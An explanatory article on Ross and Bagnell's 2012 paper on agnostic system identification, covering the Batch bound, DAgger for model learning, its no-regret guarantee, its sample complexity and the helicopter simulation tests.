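# Agnostic system identification for model-based reinforcement learning (Ross and Bagnell, 2012)

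## How a model that fits its data can yield a bad controller

System identification means building a model of a system, such as a helicopter, robot arm or chemical plant, from observations so that an engineer can design a controller with it. It is also half of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a system by first learning to predict it. Earlier theory guaranteed good control only if the true system was among the models the learner could choose from. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, ICML 2012) addresses this limitation.

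A learning problem is realizable when the class of candidate models contains the true system. An agnostic guarantee does not assume this. This matters because engineers usually choose a model class for convenience, often linear models, and few real machines are linear.

### States, costs and planners

At each time step the system is in some state, which for a helicopter comprises its position, orientation and velocities. The controller picks an action, here a setting of the flight controls, and the system moves to a new state, partly at random. $T_{sa}$ denotes the true probability distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. Each state-action pair has a cost $C(s,a)$, such as the squared distance from the point where the helicopter should hover. The designer knows $C$ but not $T$.

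A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a cost $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, so later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The states, actions, transition probabilities and costs together form a Markov decision process.

A policy, or controller, is a rule that picks an action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total cost of following policy $\pi$ from the start. A dynamics model $\hat{T}$ predicts the next state, or its distribution, from the current state and action. A planner takes a dynamics model and the cost function and computes a policy with low total cost in that model. For linear models with quadratic costs, the planner can find the exact optimum with LQR (linear quadratic regulator). For nonlinear models, a common choice is iLQR, which repeats the LQR calculation on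 local linear approximations and generally finds only a local optimum.

Model-based reinforcement learning fits a model to data, then uses the model to plan a policy. In statistical theory, a well-fitted model can be expected to predict well on new data from the same distribution. But the policy determines which states the system visits, so running the planned policy produces data from a different distribution, which may be unlike anything the model was fitted to. This difference between the states used to fit the model and the states the resulting policy visits is the train-test mismatch.

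### One gain for two regions

For example, a system's state might be a single number, with a target of 0. An input $u$ moves the state by $u$ when the state is within 1 of the target, and by $0.5u$ when it is farther away. The engineer allows only models of the form "next state = state + $b\,u$", with the same gain $b$ for all states.

If all the data come from near the target, the fit gives $b = 1$, with zero training error. When the system starts at distance 4, the planner computes an input of −4, which takes the state to 0 in the model but to 2 in reality. In this example the controller can measure the new state and correct the error, so it still reaches the target, but at a higher total cost than the model predicted. In other systems, the first error might be impossible to correct.

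Collecting the data far from the target instead gives $b = 0.5$. With that gain, the planner brings the system from 4 to 0 in one step. Close to the target, however, it applies twice the input needed, so a state at distance $d$ jumps to the same distance on the other side and oscillates indefinitely. A least-squares fit to an even mix of same-sized inputs from both regions gives $b = 0.75$, which is wrong in both places. From 4 the state lands at about 1.33, and from 0.9 it overshoots to −0.3.

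No value of $b$ is right everywhere, and more data do not help. Even a million samples from near the target would still give an estimate of $b = 1$. The best gain depends on where the controller will spend its time, which itself depends on the gain.

### Earlier remedies

The standard approach is open-loop identification, for which Ross and Bagnell cite Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification. Before designing a controller, the engineer applies inputs that are fixed in advance, regardless of the state, and varied enough to excite every mode of the system, a condition called persistent excitation. If the model class is realizable, meaning that it contains the true system, then with enough coverage the fit converges to that system wherever the data came from. The one-gain example has no true $b$, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

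Practising engineers often instead fit a model, try the resulting controller, and collect more data and refit if it performs poorly. Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Robot learning from demonstration*, used this approach to teach a robot arm to swing up a pendulum. The robot learned a reward function (the reverse of a cost function) from a demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and a planner computed the policy from the two. Copying the demonstrated motion alone was not enough. They also found it useful to add a learning component that bypassed the model, partly to compensate for "structural modeling errors", meaning that their model class was not quite right either.

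Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, turned such a loop into an algorithm with a proof. Their motive was safety. The algorithms with the best guarantees at the time deliberately drove the system into poorly understood states, and Abbeel and Ng worked with helicopters. Their first crash had come when a human pilot, exploring the limits of the flight envelope by hand, overstrained the rotor head until it disintegrated in mid-air. Their algorithm never explores on purpose:

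1. A teacher demonstrates the task, and the learner records the trajectories and the teacher's average performance.
2. The learner fits a dynamics model to all trajectories so far.
3. A planner computes a near-optimal policy for that model.
4. The learner runs this policy on the real system. If it performs about as well as the teacher, the algorithm stops. If not, the new trajectories join the data and the loop returns to step 2.

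Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy whose performance is within any chosen margin of the teacher's. The number of rounds grows at most polynomially in the inverse of that margin and in the size of the problem. Size here means the number of states and actions for a finite system, or the dimensions and coefficient sizes for a system that is linear in known features of the state.

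The proof relies on the model predicting the teacher's performance accurately, which it does, and continues to do, given enough demonstrations. The planner could have returned the teacher's policy, so the model must predict that the policy it does return will perform at least about as well. If that policy then fails in reality, the model's prediction was too high, so the policy must have visited state-action pairs that the model gets wrong. Those visits supply the data the model was missing. There is a limited number of errors to correct, so the failures must eventually stop.

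The proof requires that later data never worsen the model in the states the teacher visits, and that the number of errors be finite. Realizability guarantees both, because when a correct model exists, all the data pull the fit towards it. Neither condition holds in the one-gain example. Data from distance 4 pull $b$ below 1, which worsens the predictions near the target, and the errors never stop.

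*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, raised a different worry, that the loop computes an approximate policy from an approximate model. Good learning practice is to try to avoid such a "double approximation". Ross and Bagnell kept the two steps separate, but their analysis includes a separate term for each approximation.

The closest earlier work is in imitation learning, where a program learns a policy that copies an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the fact that a policy which errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps that is 10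 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the policy stayed among the expert's states. The paper's algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state visited, adds these answers to the data and retrains. Its guarantee comes from treating the retraining as a no-regret online learner, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If some policy in the class imitates the expert well on the aggregated data, DAgger finds one that does well on the states it visits itself. System identification has the same mismatch between the states in the training data and the states visited later, but the correct answers are easier to get, because running the system shows the true next state.

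### Batch and its bound

Ross and Bagnell first analysed the plain approach, which they call Batch, to determine how much the mismatch can hurt performance. Batch draws $m$ state-action pairs independently from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, tries each in the real system and records the next state. The distribution could come from an expert's runs, a noisy version of the trajectory that the system should follow, or uniform sampling of all state-action pairs. Batch then fits the best model in the class to these transitions, and a planner uses the model to compute a policy $\hat\pi$, which is used directly. Open-loop excitation and learning a model from watching an expert are both examples of Batch.

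How much worse can $\hat\pi$ be than some comparison policy $\pi'$, which may be any policy at all? The main tool is the simulation lemma, which relates a policy's cost in the real system to its cost in the model. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the total cost in the model, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ for the same quantity starting from state $s$. Run one policy in both worlds from the same state. The first step costs the same in each, so any difference arises from where the system goes next. Part of that difference is a one-step error: $\hat V^\pi$ averaged over the true next states differs from $\hat V^\pi$ averaged over the predicted ones. The rest is the same comparison again, one step later, from the true next state. Unrolling this gives a discounted sum of one-step errors:

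$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} D_\pi(s,a)\, \delta_\pi(s,a), \qquad \delta_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{x} \hat V^\pi(x)\,\big(T_{sa}(x) - \hat T_{sa}(x)\big)$$

Here $\delta_\pi(s,a)$ is the one-step error, $x$ ranges over the possible next states, and $D_\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the real system, with later visits discounted. For continuous systems, integrals replace the sums. So a model only needs to be accurate for the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the real system.

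The values $\hat V^\pi$ are awkward to work with, but they cannot spread over more than the cost range divided by $1-\gamma$. A one-step error is therefore at most half that spread times the L1 distance between the true and the predicted distribution, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states and runs from 0 to 2. Define

$$H = \frac{\gamma \cdot (\text{cost range})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

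Then the model misjudges a policy's total cost by at most $H/2$ times the average L1 error on the pairs that the policy visits.

The comparison needs the lemma twice, once for each policy. Adding and subtracting the costs in the model gives

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi') = \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi')\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi') - J(\pi')\big]$$

The first bracket is the planning error, which measures how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the learned model. A perfect planner makes it zero or negative. The second is the model's error in the states the learned policy visits, and the third is its error in the states the comparison policy visits. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, including Bagnell, 2023) credits the simulation lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh and presents this double use of it as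 the basis of the 2012 objective.

Batch, however, measures its errors under $\nu$, and neither policy need go where $\nu$ samples. The coverage coefficient makes the conversion. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$c_\nu^{\pi} = \sup_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

that is, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often $\nu$ samples it. The average error along the policy's path is at most this coefficient times the average error under $\nu$. Putting the pieces together yields Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 3.1. For any comparison policy $\pi'$,

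$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c_\nu^{\hat\pi} + c_\nu^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{\text{prd}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the planning error and $\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$ the model's average L1 error under $\nu$.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, so that no policy can cost more than 10 in total and $H = 90$. Suppose also that the L1 error is 0.001, so the model misplaces on average 1/2000 of the probability. Most people would call that an excellent model. If the comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of 2 and the learned policy has one of 100, the penalty is $\tfrac{100+2}{2} \times 90 \times 0.001 = 4.59$, almost half of the worst possible cost. The learned policy's coefficient contributes 4.5 of this and the comparison policy's contributes 0.09.

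More data would reduce only the estimation error in $\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$, which typically falls like $1/\sqrt{m}$. The modelling error, which is the error of the best model in the class, would remain. A learner also can't compute the L1 error from samples, because each sample gives only one next state, not the distribution it came from. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state the bound in terms of losses that a learner can minimise. Maximum likelihood, for example, minimises the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), and the L1 error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. Because of the square root, guaranteeing an L1 error of 0.001 this way requires a KL divergence of at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

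The engineer cannot knowingly choose $\nu$ to make the learned policy's coefficient small, because the coefficient depends on $\hat\pi$, which depends on the model, which depends on data drawn from $\nu$. Before training, the engineer can safely assume only the largest coefficient over all policies that the planner might return. If $\nu$ comes from running an existing base policy, that coefficient can be infinite, since the new policy may go where the base policy never went. The new policy can then be arbitrarily worse than the base policy.

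Planning makes such cases likely. In regions that $\nu$ seldom samples, a bad prediction hardly affects the fit, so the model can err in either direction. If the model makes such a region look worse than it is, the planner avoids it and the error does little harm beyond a missed opportunity. If the model makes the region look better than it is, the planner steers towards it. Optimisation therefore selects for errors of the second kind, and Vemula and colleagues list several studies in which optimal planning exploited a model's inaccuracies.

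A three-state construction in Ross and Bagnell's appendix shows this, here with illustrative numbers added. Every step at home costs 0.1. From home the system can move to a ledge, where staying costs nothing but carries a 10% chance per step of falling into a pit. Every step in the pit costs 1, and the system never leaves. Going home from the ledge costs 0.1. The exploring policy often visits the ledge but chooses to stay only 1% of the time, and otherwise goes straight home. If the model class contains only deterministic models, the best one predicts that a system that stays on the ledge never falls, and its average L1 error under $\nu$ is about 0.0006.

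Planning with this model produces a policy that walks to the ledge and stays there, at a predicted total cost of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its real cost is 4.36, while a policy that never stays on the ledge has a cost of 1. The learned policy spends nearly half of its discounted time on a choice that makes up 0.3% of the training data, so its coverage coefficient is about 152. Theorem 3.1 allows a gap of at most 3.39 between the two policies' costs, and the actual gap is 3.36. As the exploring policy's visits get shorter, the bound converges to the actual gap, so no sharper analysis could improve the guarantee for Batch in general. The bound may be very loose on easier problems, because the coefficient is the largest ratio over all state-action pairs, including those the model predicts perfectly.

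The cautious response is to explore uniformly. If $\nu$ gives every state-action pair the same probability, no policy's coefficient can exceed the number of states times the number of actions, $|S||A|$. But the modelling error is then multiplied by that number. A small problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions allows coefficients of up to 10,000, and with $H = 90$ the L1 error would have to fall to about one in a million before the bound guaranteed a penalty below 1. For continuous systems, the volume of the state-action space replaces the count. Uniform sampling also usually requires a generative model, meaning the ability to put the system into any state and try any action there. A simulator may allow this, but a real helicopter can only be flown forward from wherever it starts.

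Some dependence on $c_\nu^{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because no learner can expect to match a policy that mostly visits states where the learner has hardly any data. A good choice of $\nu$, such as the distribution of an expert's runs, keeps this coefficient small for the policies worth competing with. The dependence on $c_\nu^{\hat\pi}$ arises only because Batch collects no data from running its own policy, and Ross and Bagnell's iterative algorithm removes it by collecting that data.

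## The algorithm and its guarantee

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm makes the learned policy's own data part of the fit. They call it DAgger, after the imitation-learning algorithm it extends; the name "DAgger for model learning" keeps the two apart. Its inputs are an exploration distribution $\nu$, a fitting procedure, a planner and the known cost function. It starts from any initial guess of the model, from which the planner computes a first policy. Each round then has four steps:

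1. For each of $m$ samples, toss a fair coin. On heads, run the current policy on the real system and take one state-action pair from the run. On tails, draw a pair from $\nu$.
2. Record the next state that follows each pair and add the transition to the data.
3. Update the model. The plain version refits it to all transitions from all rounds.
4. Have the planner compute the next policy from the new model.

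The pair taken from a run must be drawn from $D_\pi$, which gives later visits less weight. To do this, the learner stops the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and keeps only the last transition. The chance of stopping at step $t$ is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, which is the weight of step $t$ in $D_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 10% of runs stop at the first step and 9% at the second, and the average run lasts 10 steps. Keeping every transition would also give the right proportions on average, but samples from the same run would depend on one another. The method only requires restarting the system and letting it run forward, so it suits machines that can't be placed in an arbitrary state. The same stopping rule works for sampling from $\nu$ if $\nu$ comes from an expert's runs.

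Planning from scratch in every round can take a lot of computation. Ross and Bagnell point out that the model often changes only slightly between rounds, so a few planning steps starting from the previous policy may be enough.

After $N$ rounds the algorithm returns all $N$ policies, and the engineer has to choose what to run. The main theorem covers two options. One is the policy with the lowest real cost, which takes test runs to find. The other is the uniform mixture, which picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each run and uses it throughout. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the $N$ policies' costs, so the best policy can't be worse than the mixture.

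The guarantee does not cover the last policy, although that policy is based on the most data and often does equally well. Ross and Bagnell prove in Lemma 4.2 that if the distributions $D_{\pi_i}$ eventually stay within an L1 distance $\epsilon^*$ of some fixed distribution, the last policy ends up at most $\epsilon^* \cdot (\text{cost range})/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the mixture. For $\gamma = 0.9$, costs between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon^* = 0.02$, this bound is 0.2. However, the distributions are not guaranteed to meet the lemma's condition.

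### Fitting as online learning

Each round's data depend on the model chosen before it, so theory that assumes one fixed data distribution doesn't apply. The analysis instead uses online learning theory, whose guarantees hold for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the learner's choices. Ross and colleagues had used this fact for imitation learning, and the 2012 paper applies it to model learning.

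In round $i$ the learner commits to a model $\hat T^i$. The planner turns it into a policy $\pi_i$, and this fixes the distribution of the round's data,

$$\rho_i = \tfrac12 \nu + \tfrac12 D_{\pi_i}$$

The round's loss $L_i$ is the expected prediction loss under $\rho_i$, so the learner pays for its model's errors on data that it did not have when it chose the model. A learner is no-regret if

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(\hat T^i) \;\le\; \min_{T'} \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(T') + \epsilon_{\text{rgt}}$$

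with an average regret $\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}$ that goes to zero as $N$ grows. The minimum runs over the models in the class.

Refitting to all the data means choosing the model with the lowest total loss so far, which is called follow-the-leader. Adding a penalty on complex models turns this into follow-the-regularized-leader. The proof only requires the learner to satisfy the inequality above, so any other no-regret method also works. For example, online gradient descent adjusts the model using only the newest batch. For convex losses, average regret typically falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and in good cases almost as fast as $1/N$.

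Plain follow-the-leader is not always no-regret. Suppose the class has two models, and each leads to a policy that visits only states where that model is wrong and the other is right. The leader can then be wrong on every new batch from the learned policy, while either fixed model would have been wrong on only about half of them. Hedge is a safer choice for a small finite class. It keeps a weight on each model and lowers that weight when the model is wrong. Vemula and colleagues use Hedge in an experiment with a two-model class.

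### Losses that samples reveal

Log likelihood can stand in for the L1 distance, as it did for Batch, because of the way KL divergence splits:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log T_{sa}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat T_{sa}(s')\big]$$

The unknown first term is the same for every candidate model, so minimising the second, which can be estimated from samples, minimises the KL divergence. The difference in log loss between two models is exactly their difference in KL. The L1 error is then at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, by the earlier bound (Lemma 3.1).

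If the model predicts a mean and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, maximising the likelihood is ordinary least-squares regression. When the true noise has that same form, $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted mean divided by the standard deviation of the noise. An L1 error of 0.001 then requires predictions accurate to about a thousandth of that standard deviation, which is very hard to meet for a nearly noiseless machine. Once the prediction error exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, the bound is above 2, the largest possible L1 distance.

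The square root also slows the bound's convergence. If the regret in log loss falls like $1/\sqrt N$ and the class contains a perfect model, the bound on the L1 error falls like $N^{-1/4}$. Making the bound ten times smaller then takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

A simpler substitute is available when the system is finite and the models are deterministic. If such a model predicts a next state that occurs with probability $p$, the L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is $2(1-p)$, twice the chance that the prediction is wrong. Fitting the model is therefore a classification problem, with the next state as the label.

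### From prediction error to cost

The guarantee follows from the three-part decomposition that also gave the bound for Batch. Write $e_i(q)$ for the average L1 error of model $\hat T^i$ under a distribution $q$, and $c'$ for the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy $\pi'$. Applied to round $i$, the decomposition gives

$$J(\pi_i) - J(\pi') \le \epsilon_{\text{oc},i} + \frac H2\, e_i(D_{\pi_i}) + \frac H2\, e_i(D_{\pi'})$$

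where $\epsilon_{\text{oc},i}$ is the planning error in that round. The last term concerns states that the comparison policy visits, where the algorithm may never go. Since $D_{\pi'}$ is nowhere more than $c'$ times $\nu$, that term is at most $\frac H2 c'\, e_i(\nu)$.

For Batch, the middle term needed the same treatment, and this brought in the learned policy's coefficient, 100 in the earlier example. Here it needs no conversion, because half of the round's data come from $D_{\pi_i}$ itself. The coefficient $c'$ is at least 1, since one probability distribution cannot lie below another everywhere. So multiplying the middle term by $c'$ can only raise the bound, and the two model terms combine:

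$$\frac H2\, c'\,\big[e_i(D_{\pi_i}) + e_i(\nu)\big] = c' H\, e_i(\rho_i)$$

Vemula and colleagues prove a related bound with the same two steps. They reweight by the coefficient and use the fact that it is at least 1.

Averaging over the rounds turns the left-hand side into the cost of the mixture policy $\bar\pi$ minus that of $\pi'$. The average of $e_i(\rho_i)$ is the online learner's average loss, which is at most the loss of the best fixed model plus the regret. The result is Theorem 4.1. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, with $\hat\pi$ now the best policy in the sequence,

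$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\bar\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c' H\,\big[\bar\epsilon_{\text{mdl}} + \bar\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}\big]$$

Here $\bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the average planning error, $\bar\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}$ is the average regret, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is the modelling error. The modelling error is the L1 error of the best model in the class on the pooled data from all rounds. If the learner minimises log loss instead, the square-root bound from Lemma 3.1 replaces the bracketed term.

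With the constants of the Batch example ($H = 90$, $c' = 2$ and a total L1 error of 0.001), the penalty is $2 \times 90 \times 0.001 = 0.18$, compared with 4.59 for Batch.

This comparison makes the new algorithm look better than it should, because the two errors are measured on different distributions. Batch needs a model that fits $\nu$, while DAgger for model learning needs one that also fits the states that all its policies visited, including the bad early ones. A simple model class may fit $\nu$ far better than it fits this pooled data. If the error on the pooled data were 0.05, the penalty would be 9, when no policy's total cost can exceed 10. With these constants, the new bound is tighter than the old one only if the error on the pooled data is less than about 25 times Batch's error on $\nu$.

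### Why exploration data must keep their share

Abbeel and Ng's loop used the teacher's demonstrations only at the start, so their share of the data shrank with every round. This is harmless in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, no model in the class matches the system everywhere, and the fitted model's errors fall where data are scarce.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal over a bridge, which the expert uses, or by a longer road. The class contains three models, none of them right about everything:

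| Candidate model | Wrong on bridge samples | Wrong on road samples | Wrong overall, half bridge data | Wrong overall, 5% bridge data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road far too short | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Bridge collapses | 100% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Slightly wrong about the road | 0% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |

If $\nu$ comes from the expert's runs, the top and bottom models both fit the data perfectly. Batch may pick the model that wrongly makes the road short, and so send the robot the long way round. DAgger for model learning may begin with the same mistake, but then half of its data come from the road, and the slightly wrong model fits best. If that model's errors don't make the road look better than the bridge, the planner switches to the bridge.

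Once the expert's share of the data has shrunk to 5%, the model in which the bridge collapses fits best. The planner therefore avoids the bridge, and each new run adds more road data. The fit keeps improving, but the robot never tries the bridge, which is the better route.

The derivation gives the price of a smaller share. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples comes from $\nu$, the factor $c'H$ in the bound becomes

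$$\frac H2 \max\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha},\ \frac{c'}{\alpha}\right)$$

With a share of one half, this is again $c'H$. With a share of 1%, an error of 0.001 allows a penalty of 9 instead of 0.18. The split need not be even (for $c' = 2$, a share of two thirds would give a slightly better bound), but the share must not approach zero.

### A good policy or a poor model class

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, which Batch lacks, is that either the algorithm finds a good policy or no model in the class has low error on the aggregated data. In the second case, the engineer needs a better model class.

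The dichotomy holds only if there have been enough rounds for the regret to become small and the planner does well on average across the learned models. Talvitie notes in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that near-optimal planning is rare in complex problems. "Good" still means good relative to policies that $\nu$ covers.

The three-state ledge example with deterministic models shows the unfavourable outcome. Gathering more data on the ledge doesn't help, because "stays on the ledge" remains the best single prediction. The algorithm keeps returning the same policy as Batch, at a cost of 4.36 instead of 1. But half of the data now come from the learned policy, so the L1 training error on the aggregated data rises to about 0.05, from 0.0006 under $\nu$ alone. An engineer who multiplies 0.05 by $H = 90$ can see that the guarantee is nearly worthless here and that the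 model class needs random transitions.

How low the error must be depends on $c'H$, and $c'$ is rarely known, so in practice the dichotomy is more useful for diagnosing problems than for certifying performance.

### How many samples

Theorem 4.1 assumes that each round's expected loss is known. Estimating it from $m$ samples per round adds an error, typically of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(Nm)}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The samples are not independent across rounds, but each is drawn from its round's distribution conditional on everything before it, which is all that martingale inequalities (concentration bounds for such sequences) require. The error shrinks as the total number of samples $Nm$ grows, so even one sample per round can be enough.

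Ross and Bagnell work out two cases, both with $m = 1$. The first is a finite system with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where the model is simply the table of observed transition frequencies. For costs between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, about

$$N \approx \frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\epsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}$$

rounds bring the cost within the average planning error plus a constant times $c'\epsilon$ of the comparison policy's. The modelling error is zero, since a full table can represent any finite system, so this case is not agnostic at all.

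The second case is agnostic. The models predict the next state using kernel support vector machines, classifiers that separate their classes in a feature space defined by a similarity function. If $K$ bounds the norm of the classifier, a measure of its complexity, then $K^2$ replaces $|S|^2|A|$, and the number of states no longer appears. The guarantee also adds a penalty of $2c'H$ times the training loss of the best such classifier in hindsight, which the engineer can compute after collecting the data.

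For finite systems, Ross and Bagnell compare their figure with that of R-max, an algorithm that treats any action that hasn't been tried enough as if it led to the best possible outcome, so that the planner tries it. They cite a bound of order $|S|^2|A|/(\epsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ for R-max, which is 1,000 times theirs when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A later variant of R-max needs about $|S||A|/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$, which is more than theirs only if there are fewer than $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ states, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

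The two methods are not directly comparable, because R-max has to find the good states itself, while DAgger for model learning is given a $\nu$ that already covers them. The bound also leaves a gap proportional to $c'\epsilon$, so the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows with $c'^2$. Without prior knowledge, the natural choice of $\nu$ is uniform, and then $c'$ can be as large as $|S||A|$. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, this could multiply the sample count by $10^8$, far more than enough to cancel DAgger's advantage. Each sample from the learned policy also takes a run of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

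In theory, finite systems can now be learned from far fewer runs. Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), puts the number at about $|S||A|/\epsilon^2$, without any $\nu$, for tasks of fixed length with total reward between 0 and 1. The 2012 result is distinctive for covering the agnostic case. Ross and Bagnell knew of only one earlier agnostic model-based method, an extension of R-max. It requires knowing how far the real system is from the model class, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the complexity of that class.

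### Two meanings of "agnostic"

Li's thesis uses "agnostic" in a stronger sense. The learner receives a class of policies and must return one that performs within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in the class, for any $\epsilon$, even if the class contains no optimal policy. Theorem 4.1 does not guarantee this. It compares the learner with the model in the class that predicts best, and the bound includes that model's error multiplied by $c'H$, which remains no matter how much data the learner collects.

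The ledge example shows how the two meanings of "agnostic" differ. One of the deterministic models predicts that staying on the ledge always ends in the pit, which is wrong nine times out of ten. But a planner that uses this model avoids the ledge and gets a cost of 1. If the policy class consists of the policies planned from each model, an agnostic policy learner in Li's sense must find a policy about as good as that one. DAgger for model learning discards the pessimistic model because it fits badly, and returns a policy with a cost of 4.36.

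A learner can meet the stronger demand by trying out every policy in the class, but this takes a number of runs proportional to the size of the class. Li cites a result that no method does much better in the worst case, when the state space and the number of possible action sequences are both large. The thesis's closest counterpart to $\nu$ is a given distribution from which the learner may draw starting states for its runs. Li proves that without further assumptions on the policies, no algorithm can use this access to learn efficiently, even when the distribution covers the system well. Ross and Bagnell avoid this obstacle by assuming that some model in the class predicts the system well, which is a weaker assumption than earlier theory made.

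## The helicopter tests and what they mean for robust control

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger for model learning on the helicopter simulator that Abbeel and Ng used in 2005. The simulator has a 21-dimensional state and 4-dimensional controls. They ran all the tests in simulation.

### LQR and iLQR

LQR, the exact planner for linear models, assumes that

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \xi_t, \qquad C(x,u) = x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$$

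where $x$ is the state's offset from its target, $u$ is the input, $\xi$ is optional Gaussian noise, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of offsets and inputs. Apart from a constant for the noise, the lowest possible future cost from a state is then also quadratic, $x^\top V x$. The calculation starts with a guess for $V$, finds the best input given that guess, updates $V$ to include the cost of the current step, and repeats until $V$ stops changing. The best input is a fixed matrix times the state, $u = Kx$.

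If the state is a single number, $A = B = Q = R = 1$ and there is no discounting, $V$ converges to 1.618 and $K$ to −0.618. Each step then removes about 62% of the offset. A larger input could remove all of it at once, but the added penalty on the input would exceed the reduction in the penalty on later offsets.

For nonlinear models, iLQR simulates the current controller and approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around the resulting trajectory. It then solves that LQR problem for a better controller and repeats the process. The approximations hold only near the trajectory, so iLQR finds only a local optimum.

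### Hovering and the nose-in funnel

In the first task, the helicopter must hover for 20 seconds, or 400 steps of 0.05 seconds. The models are linear in the offset from the hover state. The state includes the current control settings, and an action changes them. The initial model predicts that the settings change as commanded and that every other offset stays the same, so it contains no flight dynamics. The learner adds correction matrices to $A$ and $B$, with 525 entries in total, and fits them by minimising the prediction error plus a small penalty on their size.

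The second task is the nose-in funnel, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis at a fixed speed and distance with its nose pointing at the axis. It must complete four rotations of radius 5. Here the learner starts from a model linearized around hovering and fits separate corrections for each time step, which makes the model time-varying.

| Test | Standard deviation of noise on forces and torques | Model class | Transitions per round | Rounds |
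|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, no delay | 1 | Linear | 100 | 50 |
| Hover, delay of 1 | 1 | Linear | 100 | 100 |
| Nose-in funnel, no delay | 0.1 | Time-varying linear | 500 | 100 |

The delay puts the true system outside the model class. With a delay of 1, the next state depends on earlier events that the current state does not include, so no model that predicts from the current state alone can be right. Even without the delay, a linear model only approximates the nonlinear flight dynamics, though the approximation can be good near the hover point.

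Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions $\nu$:

- states and actions along the desired trajectory, with Gaussian noise added (standard deviation 0.05 for states and 0.01 for actions);
- runs of an expert controller;
- runs of the same expert with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to its controls.

The noisy trajectory requires placing the helicopter in chosen states, so it works only in a simulator. The expert also had an unusual advantage, because Ross and Bagnell built it by linearizing the simulator's true dynamics around the desired trajectory and solving the resulting problem with LQR for hovering and iLQR for the funnel.

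Ross and Bagnell compared DAgger for model learning with Batch, using each $\nu$ in turn. They also compared it with Abbeel and Ng's loop ("Abbeel's algorithm" in the paper) and with the expert. They repeated every experiment 20 times, with the same random seeds for all methods, and plotted the average total cost of test flights against the amount of data collected.

### How the methods compared

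In both hover tests, DAgger for model learning found a good controller with every $\nu$. It did so faster than Batch and ended with a clearly lower cost. Batch did well with only one $\nu$ in each test, which an engineer would have had to choose in advance. This is what the theory predicts, since only Batch's bound depends on how well $\nu$ covers the learned policy.

DAgger for model learning also eventually hovered better than the expert. Ross and Bagnell's explanation is that the strong noise and the delay, which the expert's design ignored, inevitably push the helicopter away from the hover point and into states where the expert's linear model is less accurate. DAgger instead fits its linear model to the states that its own policies visit.

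Abbeel's algorithm improved on the initial controller and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of expert data after the first round. The experiment supports this explanation fairly well, because continued sampling from the expert is the main difference between Abbeel's algorithm and DAgger with the expert as $\nu$.

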